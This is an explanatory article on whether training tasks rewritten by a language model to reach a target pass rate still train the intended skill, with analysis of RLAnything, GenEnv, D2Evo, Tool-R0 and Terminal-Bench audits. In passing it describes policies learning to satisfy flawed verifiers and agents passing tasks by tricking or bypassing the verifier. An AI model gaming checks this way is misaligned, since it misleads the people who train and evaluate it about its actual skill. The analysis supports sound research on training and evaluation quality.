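# Whether automatically rewritten training tasks still measure and train the intended skill

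## Why training tasks are rewritten, and what it means for a task to keep its purpose

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model on tasks whose outcome a program can check. The program accepts or rejects each attempt, and the training algorithm makes attempts like the accepted ones more likely. Developers use RLVR for mathematics, programming and work with software tools. A task that the model always or never solves contributes almost nothing to training, so some training systems have a second language model rewrite such tasks to make them harder or easier. Rewriting changes a task's text, files or tests, which can also change the skill the task requires.

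### Tasks, attempts and pass rates

The name RLVR comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on training open language models. The established method at the time, reinforcement learning from human feedback, scored answers with a reward model, a second network that predicts which answers people prefer. *Tulu 3* kept the training objective but replaced the reward model with a fixed verification function that gives a set reward for a correct answer and zero for any other. *Variance-Optimal State Resampling for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes RLVR as a standard recipe both for reasoning and for agents (models that act over many steps through tools).

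The policy is the model under training, and a rollout is one complete attempt by the policy at a task. The verifier is the program or answer key used to decide whether a rollout succeeded. If it accepts 3 of 8 rollouts, the task's observed pass rate is 37.5%. The pass rate depends on the policy as well as the task, so it will be different for a stronger model, or for the same model after another week of training.

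A mathematics problem needs little more than a question and an answer key, but a task for an agent has more parts. *SkillsBench* (2026), a benchmark of agent tasks, requires four: an instruction that states the goal, an environment (a sealed container with the files and software the agent works on), a reference solution that proves the task can be solved, and a verifier made of test scripts. *FACET* (2026), a system that generates tasks for command-line agents, uses two trial runs to check that these parts work together. The verifier must return 0 in a fresh container where no solution has run, and 1 in another container after the reference solution has run. A task that passes both checks is unsolved at the start and has at least one solution. A rewrite may change any of the four parts so that it no longer matches the others, for instance by adding a requirement to the instruction that the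 old tests don't check.

### Why trainers want middling pass rates

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm for RLVR, trains a policy by comparing a group of rollouts on the same task. It computes each rollout's advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward from the rollout's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. The update makes the policy's choices in rollouts with a positive advantage more probable and its choices in rollouts with a negative advantage less probable. If two of eight rollouts succeed, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each success has an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero, so the rollouts use computing time without changing the policy.

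Such groups are common. *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that in one mathematics run, all eight attempts passed or all eight failed in 51.3% of the ordinary groups of eight, even after the easiest problems had been removed.

Let $p$ be the chance that a single rollout succeeds. The reward is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, so its mean is $p$ and its variance is

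$$p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)p^2 = p(1-p).$$

This is zero at $p=0$ and $p=1$ and reaches its maximum, 0.25, at $p=0.5$. *VICO* (2026), which generates visual reasoning tasks, takes a target pass rate of exactly 0.5 from this expression. Zhu and colleagues add two further quantities that peak at the same place. One is the chance that a group of $N$ rollouts contains both a success and a failure, $1-p^N-(1-p)^N$. The other is the expected number of success–failure pairs available for comparison, $N(N-1)p(1-p)$. For groups of eight:

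| Chance of success per rollout | Variance | Chance of a mixed group | Expected success–failure pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.0475 | 34% | 2.7 |
| 0.50 | 0.2500 | 99% | 14.0 |
| 0.95 | 0.0475 | 34% | 2.7 |

At either extreme, the variance is 19% of its maximum and about two in three groups provide no training signal. The remaining groups affect training differently at each extreme. When one rollout in eight succeeds, it has an advantage of +2.65 against −0.38 for each failure, so the update depends heavily on what that rollout did. When seven succeed, the update depends heavily on the single failure.

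How quickly the training signal weakens as the pass rate $p$ moves away from 50% depends on the algorithm. Mahrooghi, Lotfi and Abbe (2026) show in *Goldilocks RL* that GRPO's division by the standard deviation leaves $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ as a factor in the size of the update, and at $p=0.05$ that factor is still 44% of its peak. Another factor in their formula matters more for rewriting. It is the difference between the average gradient of the successful rollouts and that of the failed ones, where a rollout's gradient is the direction in which the model's parameters would have to move to make it more likely. The pass rate determines how much contrast there is between successes and failures, but what the policy learns from that contrast depends on what the successful rollouts have in common and the failed ones lack. Zhu and colleagues present 50% as the pass rate where the reward signal is strongest,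 but do not claim that a whole curriculum should be set at that rate.

Practitioners accept a much wider band. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at laboratories and at companies that build training environments. Several asked for a minimum pass rate of 2–3%, or one success in 64 or 128 rollouts. One person described discarding a task once it reaches about 70%, and wanted to include some tasks at 0% because they become learnable later. A pass rate of zero may also mean that nobody could solve the task.

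The simplest response to an unhelpful pass rate is to drop the task. *LLM-as-a-Tutor* (2026) describes how trainers first filtered out tasks with extreme pass rates or sampled tasks in proportion to their reward variance, while others trained a task generator alongside the solver. Dropping tasks is expensive because each one costs 200 to 2,000 dollars, according to Barber and Denain's interviewees, and more tasks approach a 100% pass rate each time the policy improves. Rewriting moves a task that someone has already paid for back into the useful range. In *RLAnything* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026), the rewriting model is prompted to preserve "the essence of the original task", but rewrites are accepted based on the policy's accuracy.

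### What a task is for

In educational testing, a construct is the skill or ability that a task is designed to measure or train. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies the term to the capabilities of language models and contrasts them with a person's height, which a ruler measures directly. For example, an agent might be given a small code repository with one failing test and asked to fix the code. The construct might be debugging, the ability to trace a wrong result back to its cause. An observer sees only that the tests now pass and has to infer the debugging ability from that.

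In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), Samuel Messick named two ways such an inference goes wrong. One is construct underrepresentation, in which the assessment is too narrow to include important parts of the construct. Fifty repair tasks in which every fault is a loop that runs once too often would be an example, because a policy could pass them all by checking loop bounds while having little other debugging skill.

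The other threat is construct-irrelevant variance, where something other than the intended skill affects the scores. Construct-irrelevant difficulty lowers scores. Messick's example is a test of subject knowledge written in prose so demanding that poor readers score too low. In the repair task, it might be an instruction to save the corrected file in "the output folder" when the repository has two folders of that name and the verifier checks only one. Construct-irrelevant easiness raises scores, as when a stray comment beside the faulty line reveals the fault, or when the solver already knows the material.

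Wording alone can make a problem harder or easier for a model. *The Wording Effect* (2026) describes a procedure that rewords benchmark problems, discards any version whose correct answer has changed, and counts both the problems a model originally solved but fails when reworded and those it originally failed but now solves. Because the correct answer stays the same, a repeatable change in either direction suggests that something in the phrasing caused it.

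Messick concedes that what counts as irrelevant is contentious. The construct has to be written down before anyone can separate relevant from irrelevant difficulty. For example, skill in communicating mathematical ideas contaminates a test of mathematical knowledge, but it is a legitimate part of a test of the broader "mathematical power" that American teaching standards described. Similarly, the two output folders are a flaw if the construct is debugging, but they may belong in the task if the construct is working in badly documented projects and the repository gives some clue to the right folder.

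In rewritten tasks, construct drift is a change in the skill a task requires, caused by the rewriting. Suppose a model told to make the repair task harder moves the fault into a routine that computes a tax and leaves the tax rule out of the documentation. The pass rate falls from 95% to 50%. The instruction is clear, the tests are correct and the reference solution passes them, but success now depends on knowledge of tax law. A task can drift in this way without becoming defective, since it may still be a good test of a different skill.

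Gui (2026), in *When the Target Domain Changes*, uses "construct drift" differently, applying it to English proficiency tests that stay the same while students' real writing and reading come to involve AI assistance. In a rewriting loop, by contrast, the task changes while the intended skill stays fixed.

### Difficulty as a number

A pass rate mixes the strength of the solver with the hardness of the task. Item response theory (IRT), a family of statistical models from educational testing, separates them. An item, in its vocabulary, is a single question or task. The simplest version, the one-parameter or Rasch model, gives each solver an ability $\theta$ and each item a difficulty $b$, and sets

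$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-b)}}.$$

In a simple item-response model, the chance of success depends only on the gap between the solver's ability and the item's difficulty. It is 50% when the two are equal, 73% when ability is one unit higher, and 88% when it is two units higher. Richer models include other properties of the item, such as how sharply it separates strong solvers from weak ones.

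*CWE-bench* (2026), a benchmark of defensive security tasks, fitted this model to the results of eleven current agents on 250 tasks. For the task of median difficulty, the model predicts chances of success of 77%, 61% and 42% for the top, middle and lower tiers of agents. Inverting the formula puts the top tier 1.21 units above that task's difficulty, the middle tier 0.45 units above it and the lower tier 0.32 units below it. For a task one unit harder, the model would predict 55%, 37% and 21%.

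The same arithmetic applies to rewriting. Suppose the policy passes a seed task, the original from which rewrites are made, 90% of the time. The task's difficulty is then 2.2 units below the policy's ability. If the same version of the policy passes the rewrite half the time, the rewrite added 2.2 units of difficulty. An acceptance rule sets the condition a rewrite must meet to enter the training set. A rule that requires a pass rate between 20% and 80% admits rewrites whose difficulty is within about 1.4 units of the policy's ability. Results from one policy give only the gap between its ability and each task's difficulty. Placing tasks and solvers on a common scale requires several solvers that attempt overlapping sets of tasks.

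*RIDE* (2025) uses the model when rewriting mathematics questions to change their difficulty. In *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*, Krsteski and Meyer (2026) fitted it to 5,230 tasks from 17 agent benchmarks. They warn that the fitted difficulty summarises how hard a task appears to be, and may also reflect whether the task is feasible, how strict the verifier is, how familiar the material is, and noise. The 2.2 units in the example could therefore come from harder debugging or from the tax law.

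### Measuring a skill and training it

Barber and Denain report that customers use the same kinds of tasks for training and benchmarking, though requests for training are far more common. However, a task can be suitable for one use but not the other.

In the example with two output folders, suppose the policy repairs the fault in 60% of rollouts and, independently, picks the folder that the verifier checks in half of them. The pass rate is 30%, which badly understates the policy's debugging ability, so the task is a poor measure of debugging. It is still of some use for training, because all the accepted rollouts contain a correct repair, compared with only 43% of the rejected ones. The update therefore favours correct repairs, along with a lucky choice of folder. If the policy improves until it always repairs the fault, the pass rate rises to the supposed optimum of 50%. Success then depends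 only on the choice of folder, so all the remaining signal trains the policy to guess the folder.

A task can also measure a skill without training it. A sound, hard problem that the policy never solves can distinguish stronger models from weaker ones, but it produces no update in GRPO. Training on a task also makes it a worse measure, because after many repetitions familiarity raises the policy's score on that task whether or not the general skill has improved.

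A model's improvement over its untrained version is weak evidence that the training tasks taught the intended skill. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model on 12,769 problems whose recorded answers were all wrong, so a pass was no evidence of correct mathematics. The trained model still beat the untrained one when each had a single attempt at each test problem. But a model rewarded only for putting its answer in a box did as well or better, and training on correct answers gave accuracy 8.5% to 10% higher. With several attempts per problem, the model trained on wrong answers did worse than the untrained one. Earlier work had found wrong answers nearly harmless, but Zhu and Kang traced much of that result to the data, where at least 16% of the supposedly wrong answers were right.

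Showing that a rewritten task still measures its construct requires evidence about what success on the task means. Messick's list of such evidence includes expert judgement of the content, records of how solvers reach their answers, and correlations with other measures. For an agent, the records are the transcripts of its rollouts. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) states that scores on a language-model benchmark should correlate with scores on tests of similar abilities, and only with those. A debugging task fails that requirement if its scores correlate more strongly with knowledge of tax law than with scores on other debugging tasks.

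Whether training on the rewrites teaches the skill is a causal question, so answering it takes an experiment. Researchers need to train copies of one policy with equal computing budgets, some on the rewrites and others on an alternative such as the seed tasks, and then compare them on tasks that the rewriting loop never touched. Those comparison tasks must themselves be valid measures of the skill. If they share the rewrites' flaw, a policy that has learned to guess the right folder will look like a better debugger.

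## How a loop that rewrites tasks to a target pass rate works

During training, RLAnything, which Wang and colleagues published in February 2026, changes the policy, a reward model that criticises the policy's individual steps, and the tasks. They tested it in three settings. In OSWorld, the policy operates a desktop computer from screenshots, and scripts check the result. ALFWorld is a text game about finding, cleaning, heating and moving household objects, in which the policy picks each action from a numbered list. The third setting is ordinary programming problems with unit tests.

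### One round of the loop

A training step starts with rollouts. In the desktop setting, the loop draws 12 tasks, and the policy, an 8-billion-parameter model, attempts each one eight times. ALFWorld also uses eight rollouts per task, and coding uses 32. The verifier scores each rollout 1 for success or −1 for failure.

In the two agent settings, the reward model then judges every step three times. Each time, it writes out its reasoning and gives a score of 1, or −1 if the step was wrong or brought the goal no closer. The policy's reward for a step is the rollout's outcome plus the average of the three scores. In a failed rollout, a sensible step can therefore get 0 while a bad one gets −2. This means that even a task the policy fails all eight times provides some training signal, which it would not under plain GRPO.

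Wang and colleagues still want intermediate pass rates, partly because the reward model trains on the same rollouts. They prove that when nearly all rollouts fail, the reward model's training objective puts nearly all its weight on judging failed rollouts, and when nearly all succeed, on judging successful ones.

A language model next condenses the criticism. For a desktop task, it explains what went wrong at each step that received at least one −1, using at most two sentences per step. It then reduces the explanations for the whole rollout to two sentences, naming a repeated error only once. In ALFWorld, it reads the complete failed rollout, with marks on the steps that received −1 all three times. In coding, the reward model writes unit tests instead of judging steps, and the criticism is the record of which tests the policy's programs failed.

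The summary is only as good as the criticism it is based on. Wang and colleagues compared the reward model's judgements with the majority verdict of a stronger model. Before training, the two agreed on 86.0% of desktop steps but only 47.0% of ALFWorld steps, and training raised the ALFWorld figure to 56.4%. With only two possible verdicts, random guessing would produce 50% agreement, so the summaries behind the ALFWorld rewrites may often be wrong about which step was at fault.

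The loop uses a rewriter model to make tasks harder if their pass rate is above 0.8 and easier if it is below 0.2. Other tasks stay unchanged. The rewriter is Qwen3-4B, an open language model half the size of the desktop policy, and it is not trained during the run.

The policy attempts the rewritten task in the following training step. Write $q$ for the original task, $q'$ for the rewrite and $\mathrm{acc}$ for the observed pass rate. The acceptance rule has one condition for each direction:

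$$\text{harder: } 0.2 < \mathrm{acc}(q') < \mathrm{acc}(q) \qquad\qquad \text{easier: } \mathrm{acc}(q) < \mathrm{acc}(q') < 0.8$$

If the rewrite meets its condition, it replaces the original in the task set, and the rollouts used to check the condition also go into the next policy update. Otherwise, the original stays.

Neither condition requires the new pass rate to lie between 0.2 and 0.8. A rewrite that takes a task from eight successes to seven counts as harder and enters the set, although its pass rate of 0.875 is still above the upper threshold. The rule does guarantee at least one success, which is why comments in the pseudocode call accepted rewrites "safe".

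### What the rewriter may change

Desktop tasks allow the least freedom, because every new objective needs a new verifier script. The rewriter picks from a list of templates, each pairing an instruction with its own verifier, and rewords the instruction. To make a task easier, it can add hints that address the errors in the summary. To make a task harder, it can remove hints or, in the words of the appendix, "make the instruction more ambiguous". The verifier still checks for the result that the template specifies, so a vaguer instruction may not give the policy enough information to identify that result. This is the same construct-irrelevant difficulty as in the debugging task with two output folders.

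Wang and colleagues prepared additional templates for only 47 of the 230 training tasks. The difficulty of the other 183 can change only through wording, and once a task has no hints left to remove, the rewriter can do little to make it harder except specify less. The additional templates usually make a task smaller or larger. One spreadsheet task asks for monthly totals and a line chart, and its variants drop the chart, cover only three months or ask for January's total alone. Some variants also remove an ability that the original task requires. One presentation task asks for a yellow background on every slide that shows real people, but its easiest variant names slide 2, so the model no longer has to find the slides that show real people.

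In ALFWorld, the rewriter may change only the object and the receptacle in a goal such as "place a remote control in an armchair". The frame, "place an object in a receptacle", stays fixed. The rewriter receives a list of everything in the simulated home, with locations and the receptacles that can hold each object. The prompt recommends rare objects and longer searches for a harder task, and common objects for an easier one.

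The rewriter, a single small model, has the most freedom in coding, where it writes both the new problem and the unit tests that judge solutions. The appendix includes the rewriting prompts for the two agent settings but not for coding.

### The published examples

In one desktop task, the policy had to make a pivot table showing the total revenue for each type of promotion, with the promotion names as column headers. It failed all eight attempts. The rewritten task requires the same table but adds three pieces of advice: put "Promotion" in the column fields, open the pivot table from the Insert menu, and don't confuse the "Date" and "Promotion" fields. The policy then succeeded once in eight attempts, and this pass rate of 0.125 was high enough for the rewrite to be accepted. The rate is still below 0.2, so the task would qualify for further easing the next time the loop drew it.

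Another desktop task, copying a "Revenue" column to a new sheet, was too easy for the policy. The rewriter switched to a prepared template that also asks the policy to rename the copied column "Profit", and the pass rate fell from 1.0 to 0.625.

The ALFWorld goal with the remote control also had a pass rate of 1.0. In its reasoning about how to make the goal harder, the rewriter considered a key chain but rejected it after counting three in the home. It then proposed putting the home's only credit card in the armchair. The pass rate fell to 0.25, or two successes in eight. The rule would have rejected the rewrite if there had been only one success. To make another goal easier, the rewriter replaced "clean a potato and put it in the microwave" with the same task for a cup, because the home contained three cups and only two potatoes. The pass rate rose from 0.125 to 0.5.

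All four edits moved the pass rate in the requested direction, but in different ways. They added advice on how to do the job, added an operation, or made objects harder or easier to find.

### The case that accepted tasks are sound

Wang and colleagues rely partly on restrictions that apply before any rollout. The desktop prompt forbids the rewriter from inventing a new task or departing from the essential meaning of the chosen template. The ALFWorld prompt fixes the frame of the goal. Wang and colleagues say the purpose is to keep the task set from drifting too far from the original distribution. Because each desktop template comes with its own verifier, a rewriter that obeys the prompt also cannot pair an instruction for one objective with a script that checks another. The loop has no separate step that compares the finished wording with the template.

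They also tested the accepted tasks by having a much stronger model attempt each one 16 times. The model solved 96.0% of desktop tasks, 96.7% of ALFWorld tasks and 94.2% of coding tasks at least once. They conclude that the acceptance rule filters out incorrect tasks.

The result is good evidence that most accepted tasks are solvable, meaning that some attempt satisfies the verifier. It is weaker evidence that the rule works, because the corresponding shares for rejected rewrites and the original tasks are not reported. If 95% of the rejected rewrites were solvable too, the rule would have done little to filter out unsolvable tasks.

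One success in 16 attempts is also a lenient standard. A task on which the stronger model succeeds by luck 17% of the time has a 95% chance of meeting it. In the debugging task with two output folders, a model that always repairs the fault and picks a folder at random would almost certainly succeed at least once. In the version that depends on an undocumented tax rule, a model that knows the tax law would succeed too. In coding tasks, if the rewriter's unit tests accept wrong programs, the stronger model passes more easily and the task looks sounder. A task can also be solvable but require a different skill than it did before the rewrite.

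### How often chance alone gets a rewrite accepted

Eight rollouts give a rough estimate of a pass rate. The loop also selects tasks for their extreme first scores, and an extreme score is likely to be followed by a more moderate one even if the task has not changed.

Suppose the rewriter returns a task that is exactly as hard as the original, with a true pass rate of 0.9. If the original scored 8 of 8, the "harder" condition accepts any second score from 2 to 7. Scores of 0 and 1 are so unlikely here that they can be ignored, which leaves

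$$P(\text{accept}) \approx 1 - 0.9^8 = 0.57.$$

For a task with a true pass rate of 0.05 that first scored 0 of 8, the "easier" condition accepts any second score from 1 to 6. Almost every score above zero falls in that range, so

$$P(\text{accept}) \approx 1 - 0.95^8 = 0.34.$$

| First score | Second scores the rule accepts | True pass rate, unchanged | Chance of acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 of 8 | 2 to 7 | 0.90 | 57% |
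| 7 of 8 | 2 to 6 | 0.90 | 19% |
| 1 of 8 | 2 to 6 | 0.05 | 6% |
| 0 of 8 | 1 to 6 | 0.05 | 34% |

If a task first scores 8 of 8, a rewrite that lowers its true pass rate to 0.5 has a 96% chance of being accepted. That is only 1.7 times the chance for a rewrite that changed nothing, so acceptance is weak evidence that a rewrite changed the task's difficulty.

More rollouts would not solve the problem. Averaged over all possible first scores, a task with a true pass rate of 0.9 has a 32% chance of triggering a request for a harder version and then having an equally hard one accepted. With 32 rollouts, the number used in coding, that chance rises to 42%. Any drop in score is enough for acceptance, and more rollouts make ties less likely. More rollouts would help if the rule also required a minimum drop.

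This calculation supports some of the published examples more than others. If the true pass rate had stayed at 0.9, a second score as low as the renamed column's 5 of 8 would occur about 4% of the time, and one as low as the credit card's 2 of 8 would almost never occur. Chance alone would often produce the pivot table's rise from zero successes to one, so that rise is weak evidence of whether the advice helped.

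The two scores also come from slightly different policies. The detailed pseudocode updates the policy after it attempts the original task and before it attempts the rewrite. A single update has a small effect, and sampling noise probably matters more, but any improvement in the policy makes the rewrite more likely to count as "easier".

An accidental acceptance does no harm if the rewrite is a faithful paraphrase, but the same rule can also accept an edit that changed what the task is about without changing its difficulty. Wang and colleagues report that the number of accepted tasks grows roughly linearly over training, and take this as a sign that the method can scale up the supply of tasks. Accidental acceptances at a steady rate would also contribute to that growth.

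### How related systems decide what to train on

RLAnything uses the pass rate to filter the output of a fixed rewriter. Three related systems also use it as a reward, which trains the model that writes the tasks to hit a target pass rate. If writing ambiguous tasks is an easy way to reach a middling pass rate, that model could learn to write more of them, whereas a fixed rewriter produces them at a constant rate.

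Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *GenEnv*, trained a task generator alongside an agent that uses tools. The generator produces a batch of variations, often on one seed task, and the agent attempts them. If $\hat p$ is the share that succeeds, the generator's reward is

$$R = e^{-\beta(\hat p - 0.5)^2},$$

where $\beta$ sets how sharply the reward falls away from the target. Because $\hat p$ describes a batch, a mixture of trivial and impossible tasks can earn the full reward: if two variations always succeed and two always fail, $\hat p$ is exactly 0.5, yet none of the four gives the agent both successes and failures to compare. Batches more than 0.1 away from the target do not count towards the generator's updates. The filter does not apply to the agent, whose training pool takes any attempt that is well formed and that the checker can score.

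Guo and colleagues also derive a limit on how often noise misleads the generator. Take two types of task whose true pass rates lie at distances $\Delta_1 < \Delta_2$ from the target. With $n$ attempts at each, the chance that the worse-matched type earns at least as much reward is at most

$$4\,e^{-\frac{2}{9}(\Delta_2-\Delta_1)^2 n}.$$

For true pass rates of 0.5 and 0.9, this limit on the error rate drops below 100% only at 39 attempts and below 5% at 124. The limit overstates the error, and an exact calculation for eight attempts gives a rate of about 10%. That is tolerable for a generator that averages over many batches, but less so for a decision about a single task.

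New mathematics problems also lack answers to check against. *D2Evo* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) starts from real problems of medium difficulty for the current solver and trains a question writer to produce similar ones. The solver attempts each new problem ten times, and its most common answer becomes the answer key. The question writer earns full reward if 40% to 60% of the attempts match that key. The "pass rate" here therefore measures how consistent the solver is, and if the solver usually makes the same mistake on a problem, that mistake becomes the answer key.

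To see how often this happens, Zhang and colleagues compared the majority answers with those of a stronger model, GPT-5.2. With their 4-billion-parameter model, the answers agreed on 33.7% of the problems the untrained writer produced and 76.5% of those it produced after three rounds of training. Because the answers still differed on about a quarter of the problems, the system also has GPT-5.2 check them before the solver trains on them.

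The question writer's prompt requires each new problem to need knowledge of a given subject and forbids close resemblance to the example problem. The paper describes no separate check that problems fit the subject, though its sample problems suggest that one would be useful. Under the label "prealgebra", the first round has a question about reversing a percentage discount, while the third round has a divisibility problem that asks for how many integers $m$ the fraction $m/(30-m)$ is the cube of an integer. One first-round geometry problem gives an isosceles triangle whose three vertices lie on a single straight line.

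*Tool-R0* (Acikgoz, Qian and colleagues, 2026), a system for training models to call software tools, has the most extensive automatic checks. Its generator writes a user's request, a menu of available tools and the correct tool call. The system estimates the pass rate from eight attempts by the solver. The difficulty reward is at its maximum for pass rates between 0.25 and 0.75 and declines gradually outside that range, so one success in eight still earns 58% of the maximum. A task that the solver never solves earns nothing, because it is probably ambiguous or impossible.

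The generator also earns reward if the tool in the answer exists in the menu, if the call includes every required argument, and if the argument values appear in the request. The last condition reduces construct-irrelevant difficulty, since a solver can't be expected to supply a customer number that nobody has mentioned. But it also discourages tasks in which the solver has to work out a value, such as the date in a request for a flight "next Tuesday". Training only on requests that spell out every value would underrepresent the skill of using tools.

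The solver in Tool-R0 also scores how well each request and answer fit together. After training the generator, Acikgoz and colleagues have it write 10,000 tasks. They remove near-duplicates and tasks where the solver's answers do not consistently match the supplied answer. They then keep 2,000, deliberately including easy and hard tasks as well as medium ones.

*CuES* (Mai, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) has an agent explore a software environment and turns stretches of its activity into tasks. Each task keeps the sequence of actions that inspired it as a guideline. A second agent attempts the task using the guideline, and a judge, also a language model, checks whether it reached the goal and followed the guideline apart from small detours. CuES has no target pass rate. With the default settings, 62% of candidate tasks passed in AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps, and 17% in WebShop, a simulated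 online shop.

Of everything in these systems, the check on the route comes closest to testing skill, because it covers how an agent succeeded as well as whether it did. But it applies only to the original task. Mai and colleagues later make easier versions by adding parts of the guideline to the instruction, and they describe no further test of those versions. The added hints are unlikely to make a task impossible, but they can turn a task about finding a procedure into one about following it.

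| System | Target pass rate | What admits a task to training | Any check besides the pass rate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLAnything, by Wang and colleagues | 0.2 to 0.8 | A score that moves in the requested direction without passing the far threshold | No |
| GenEnv, by Guo and colleagues | 0.5 across a batch | An attempt that is well formed and that the checker can score | Yes, but only of format |
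| D2Evo, by Zhang and colleagues | 0.4 to 0.6 | Agreement with the solver's majority answer within the target range | Yes, GPT-5.2 checks the answer |
| Tool-R0, by Acikgoz and colleagues | 0.25 to 0.75 | Consistent agreement with the supplied answer, then selection for a mix of difficulties | Yes, of tools, arguments, coherence and duplicates |
| CuES, by Mai and colleagues | None | A successful run along the recorded route | Yes, a judge checks the goal and the route |

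There is good evidence that targeting a particular difficulty helps training. When Acikgoz and colleagues removed the difficulty reward, average accuracy on five tool-use benchmarks fell from 47.8% to 43.5%, and replacing the reward's gradual decline with hard cut-offs lowered accuracy nearly as much. Zhang and colleagues' scores on mathematics benchmarks fell by about two percentage points when they chose the example problems at random instead of by difficulty. GenEnv's trained generator outperformed an untrained version by 12.3%. RLAnything scored higher on separate test tasks with rewriting than without it. None of these comparisons held difficulty constant while varying whether the new tasks kept the skill of the old ones.

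## What a pass rate cannot tell about a task

Suppose that in a seed task, the policy must use a file of a shop's sales to find the date on which the shop took the most money, and write it as year-month-day. The construct is data analysis. The policy succeeds in all eight rollouts, so the loop triggers a rewrite to make the task harder. The rewriter changes the required date format to "in numbers, separated by slashes" and changes the verifier to expect 04/03/2026 for 4 March. The new instruction doesn't specify whether the day or the month comes first. The policy still finds the right date every time, but in half of its rollouts it writes the month first, and the verifier rejects those.

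The pass rate is now 50%, the supposed optimum, and RLAnything's rule accepts such a rewrite 96% of the time. The rule is just as likely to accept a rewrite that requires harder analysis and that the policy also gets right half the time. Acceptance is therefore no evidence of which kind the rewriter has produced. Telling them apart requires other evidence, such as results from several different solvers.

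During training, when four of eight rollouts pass, each day-first answer has an advantage of +1 and each month-first answer has an advantage of −1. The policy learns to put the day first, and its pass rate climbs towards 100%. The training curve looks the same as it would if the policy were getting better at data analysis.

### Partial defects pass the lower threshold

A minimum pass rate above zero removes tasks that no attempt can pass. If the verifier expected a date that appears nowhere in the file, every rollout would fail, so the rewrite would be rejected and the original task would stay in the set. The minimum is much less effective against an ambiguous instruction, because some rollouts happen to choose the reading that the verifier accepts. The table assumes that the policy always does the analysis correctly and is equally likely to choose each reading, only one of which the verifier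 accepts.

| Readings of the instruction | Pass rate | Chance of acceptance after a first score of 8 of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 96% |
| 3 | 33% | 80% |
| 4 | 25% | 63% |
| 10 | 10% | 19% |
| Verifier accepts none | 0% | 0% |

A request for an easier version can go wrong in the opposite direction. Suppose a task asks for monthly sales in euros from a file that mixes currencies, and the policy converts the currencies wrongly in all eight rollouts. The rewriter replaces the tests with ones that check that the output has one row per month but don't check the totals. The policy still converts the currencies wrongly, but it gets the layout right in half of its rollouts, so the pass rate rises from zero to 50%. The rule again accepts the rewrite 96% of the time, and training then rewards the policy for the layout.

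FACET's two trial runs would not catch either defect. Both verifiers return 0 in a fresh container, because no output file exists yet, and 1 after the reference solution runs, which writes the day first in one task and produces correct totals in the other.

Three quantities determine the pass rate in these examples. Let $s$ be the chance that a rollout does the intended work correctly, $a$ the chance that the verifier accepts correct work, and $f$ the chance that it accepts incorrect work. Then

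$$p = s\,a + (1-s)\,f.$$

Rollouts give an estimate of $p$ only, and very different tasks share the same value:

| Task | $s$ | $a$ | $f$ | Pass rate | Correct work among accepted rollouts | Correct work among rejected rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound and hard | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 50% | 100% | 0% |
| Two readings | 1 | 0.5 | any | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Lenient verifier | 0 | any | 0.5 | 50% | 0% | 0% |
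| Several smaller defects | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 50% | 96% | 64% |

In the two-readings task and the task with the lenient verifier, the accepted and rejected rollouts do not differ in the intended skill, so a GRPO update cannot reinforce it. The last task trains the skill, but more weakly than its pass rate suggests.

### What lies behind a pass rate of zero

Lue Chee Lip, Moraski and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?*, examined the other end of the scale, where every attempt fails. They used the production record of Terminal-Bench 3, a benchmark of command-line tasks for agents. The record covers 639 scored tasks and 28,801 runs, of which 21,219 are ordinary attempts by agents. The rest are controls: 1,605 runs in which the verifier judged the task author's reference solution, 1,309 in which it judged an empty solution, and 4,668 in which an agent was told to pass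 by any available route.

On 125 tasks, no agent passed in an ordinary attempt. The auditors put each of these tasks through a fixed sequence of checks and gave it the first label that applied:

| Finding, in the order of the checks | Tasks |
|---|---|
| The reference solution fails | 14 |
| Infrastructure faults cause at least half of the ordinary failures | 8 |
| The task is passable only by bypassing the verifier | 4 |
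| The reference solution passes in every recorded run | 78 |
| The evidence does not establish that the task is solvable | 21 |

The 78 tasks that survived may be truly difficult, but a zero pass rate is not evidence of difficulty for the other 47 (38% of the total). Agents failed all 33 attempts at one surviving task, and the median attempt produced about 275,000 tokens of output. Another task also had a zero pass rate, but infrastructure faults ended all 18 attempts before any substantive work began.

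Surviving the checks is a modest standard, and for 53 of the 78 tasks it depends on a single run of the reference solution. If a policy always wrote the month first in the shop task, the pass rate would be zero, the reference solution would pass, and the task would survive every check. Lue Chee Lip and colleagues also note that agents may spend most of their effort on setup and software dependencies, so failing a surviving task does not necessarily mean failing at the intended problem.

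The record also includes 555 submissions that never entered the benchmark. A language model read the review discussions and assigned each submission one main reason for rejection. For the submissions that agents had attempted, the mean pass rates were:

| Main reason for rejection | Mean pass rate |
|---|---|
| Verifier tied too closely to one solution, or task too hard | 0.10 |
| Ambiguous or underspecified instruction | 0.17 |
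| Broken or nondeterministic setup | 0.18 |
| Verifier that agents can trick | 0.41 |
| Poor quality or faulty metadata | 0.45 |
| Too easy | 0.64 |

Pass rates separate the extremes, but ambiguous and broken tasks have nearly the same mean, and tasks with a verifier that agents can trick have a mean near the centre of a typical target range. A mean also doesn't show how individual tasks are spread, since a mean of 0.41 could come from many tasks near 0.41 or from a mix of tasks that agents always pass and tasks they never pass. The distribution for the 349 attempted tasks that the benchmark rejected is a better guide. About 31% had pass rates above 0.5, about 42% had pass rates of 0.2 or less, and the remaining 27% fell in between. A filter for pass rates between 0.2 and 0.8 would therefore have admitted at least 27% of these tasks.

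These labels are rough. The model read the discussions only once and gave one reason per task, even when a task had several faults. In a separate check on 53 contested runs, the majority vote of a panel of automatic judges matched the human label in 41. The tasks also came from benchmark contributors, who had reason to look for things agents fail at, rather than from a rewriting loop. The proportions may therefore be quite different in tasks a loop produces, although the same faults can occur.

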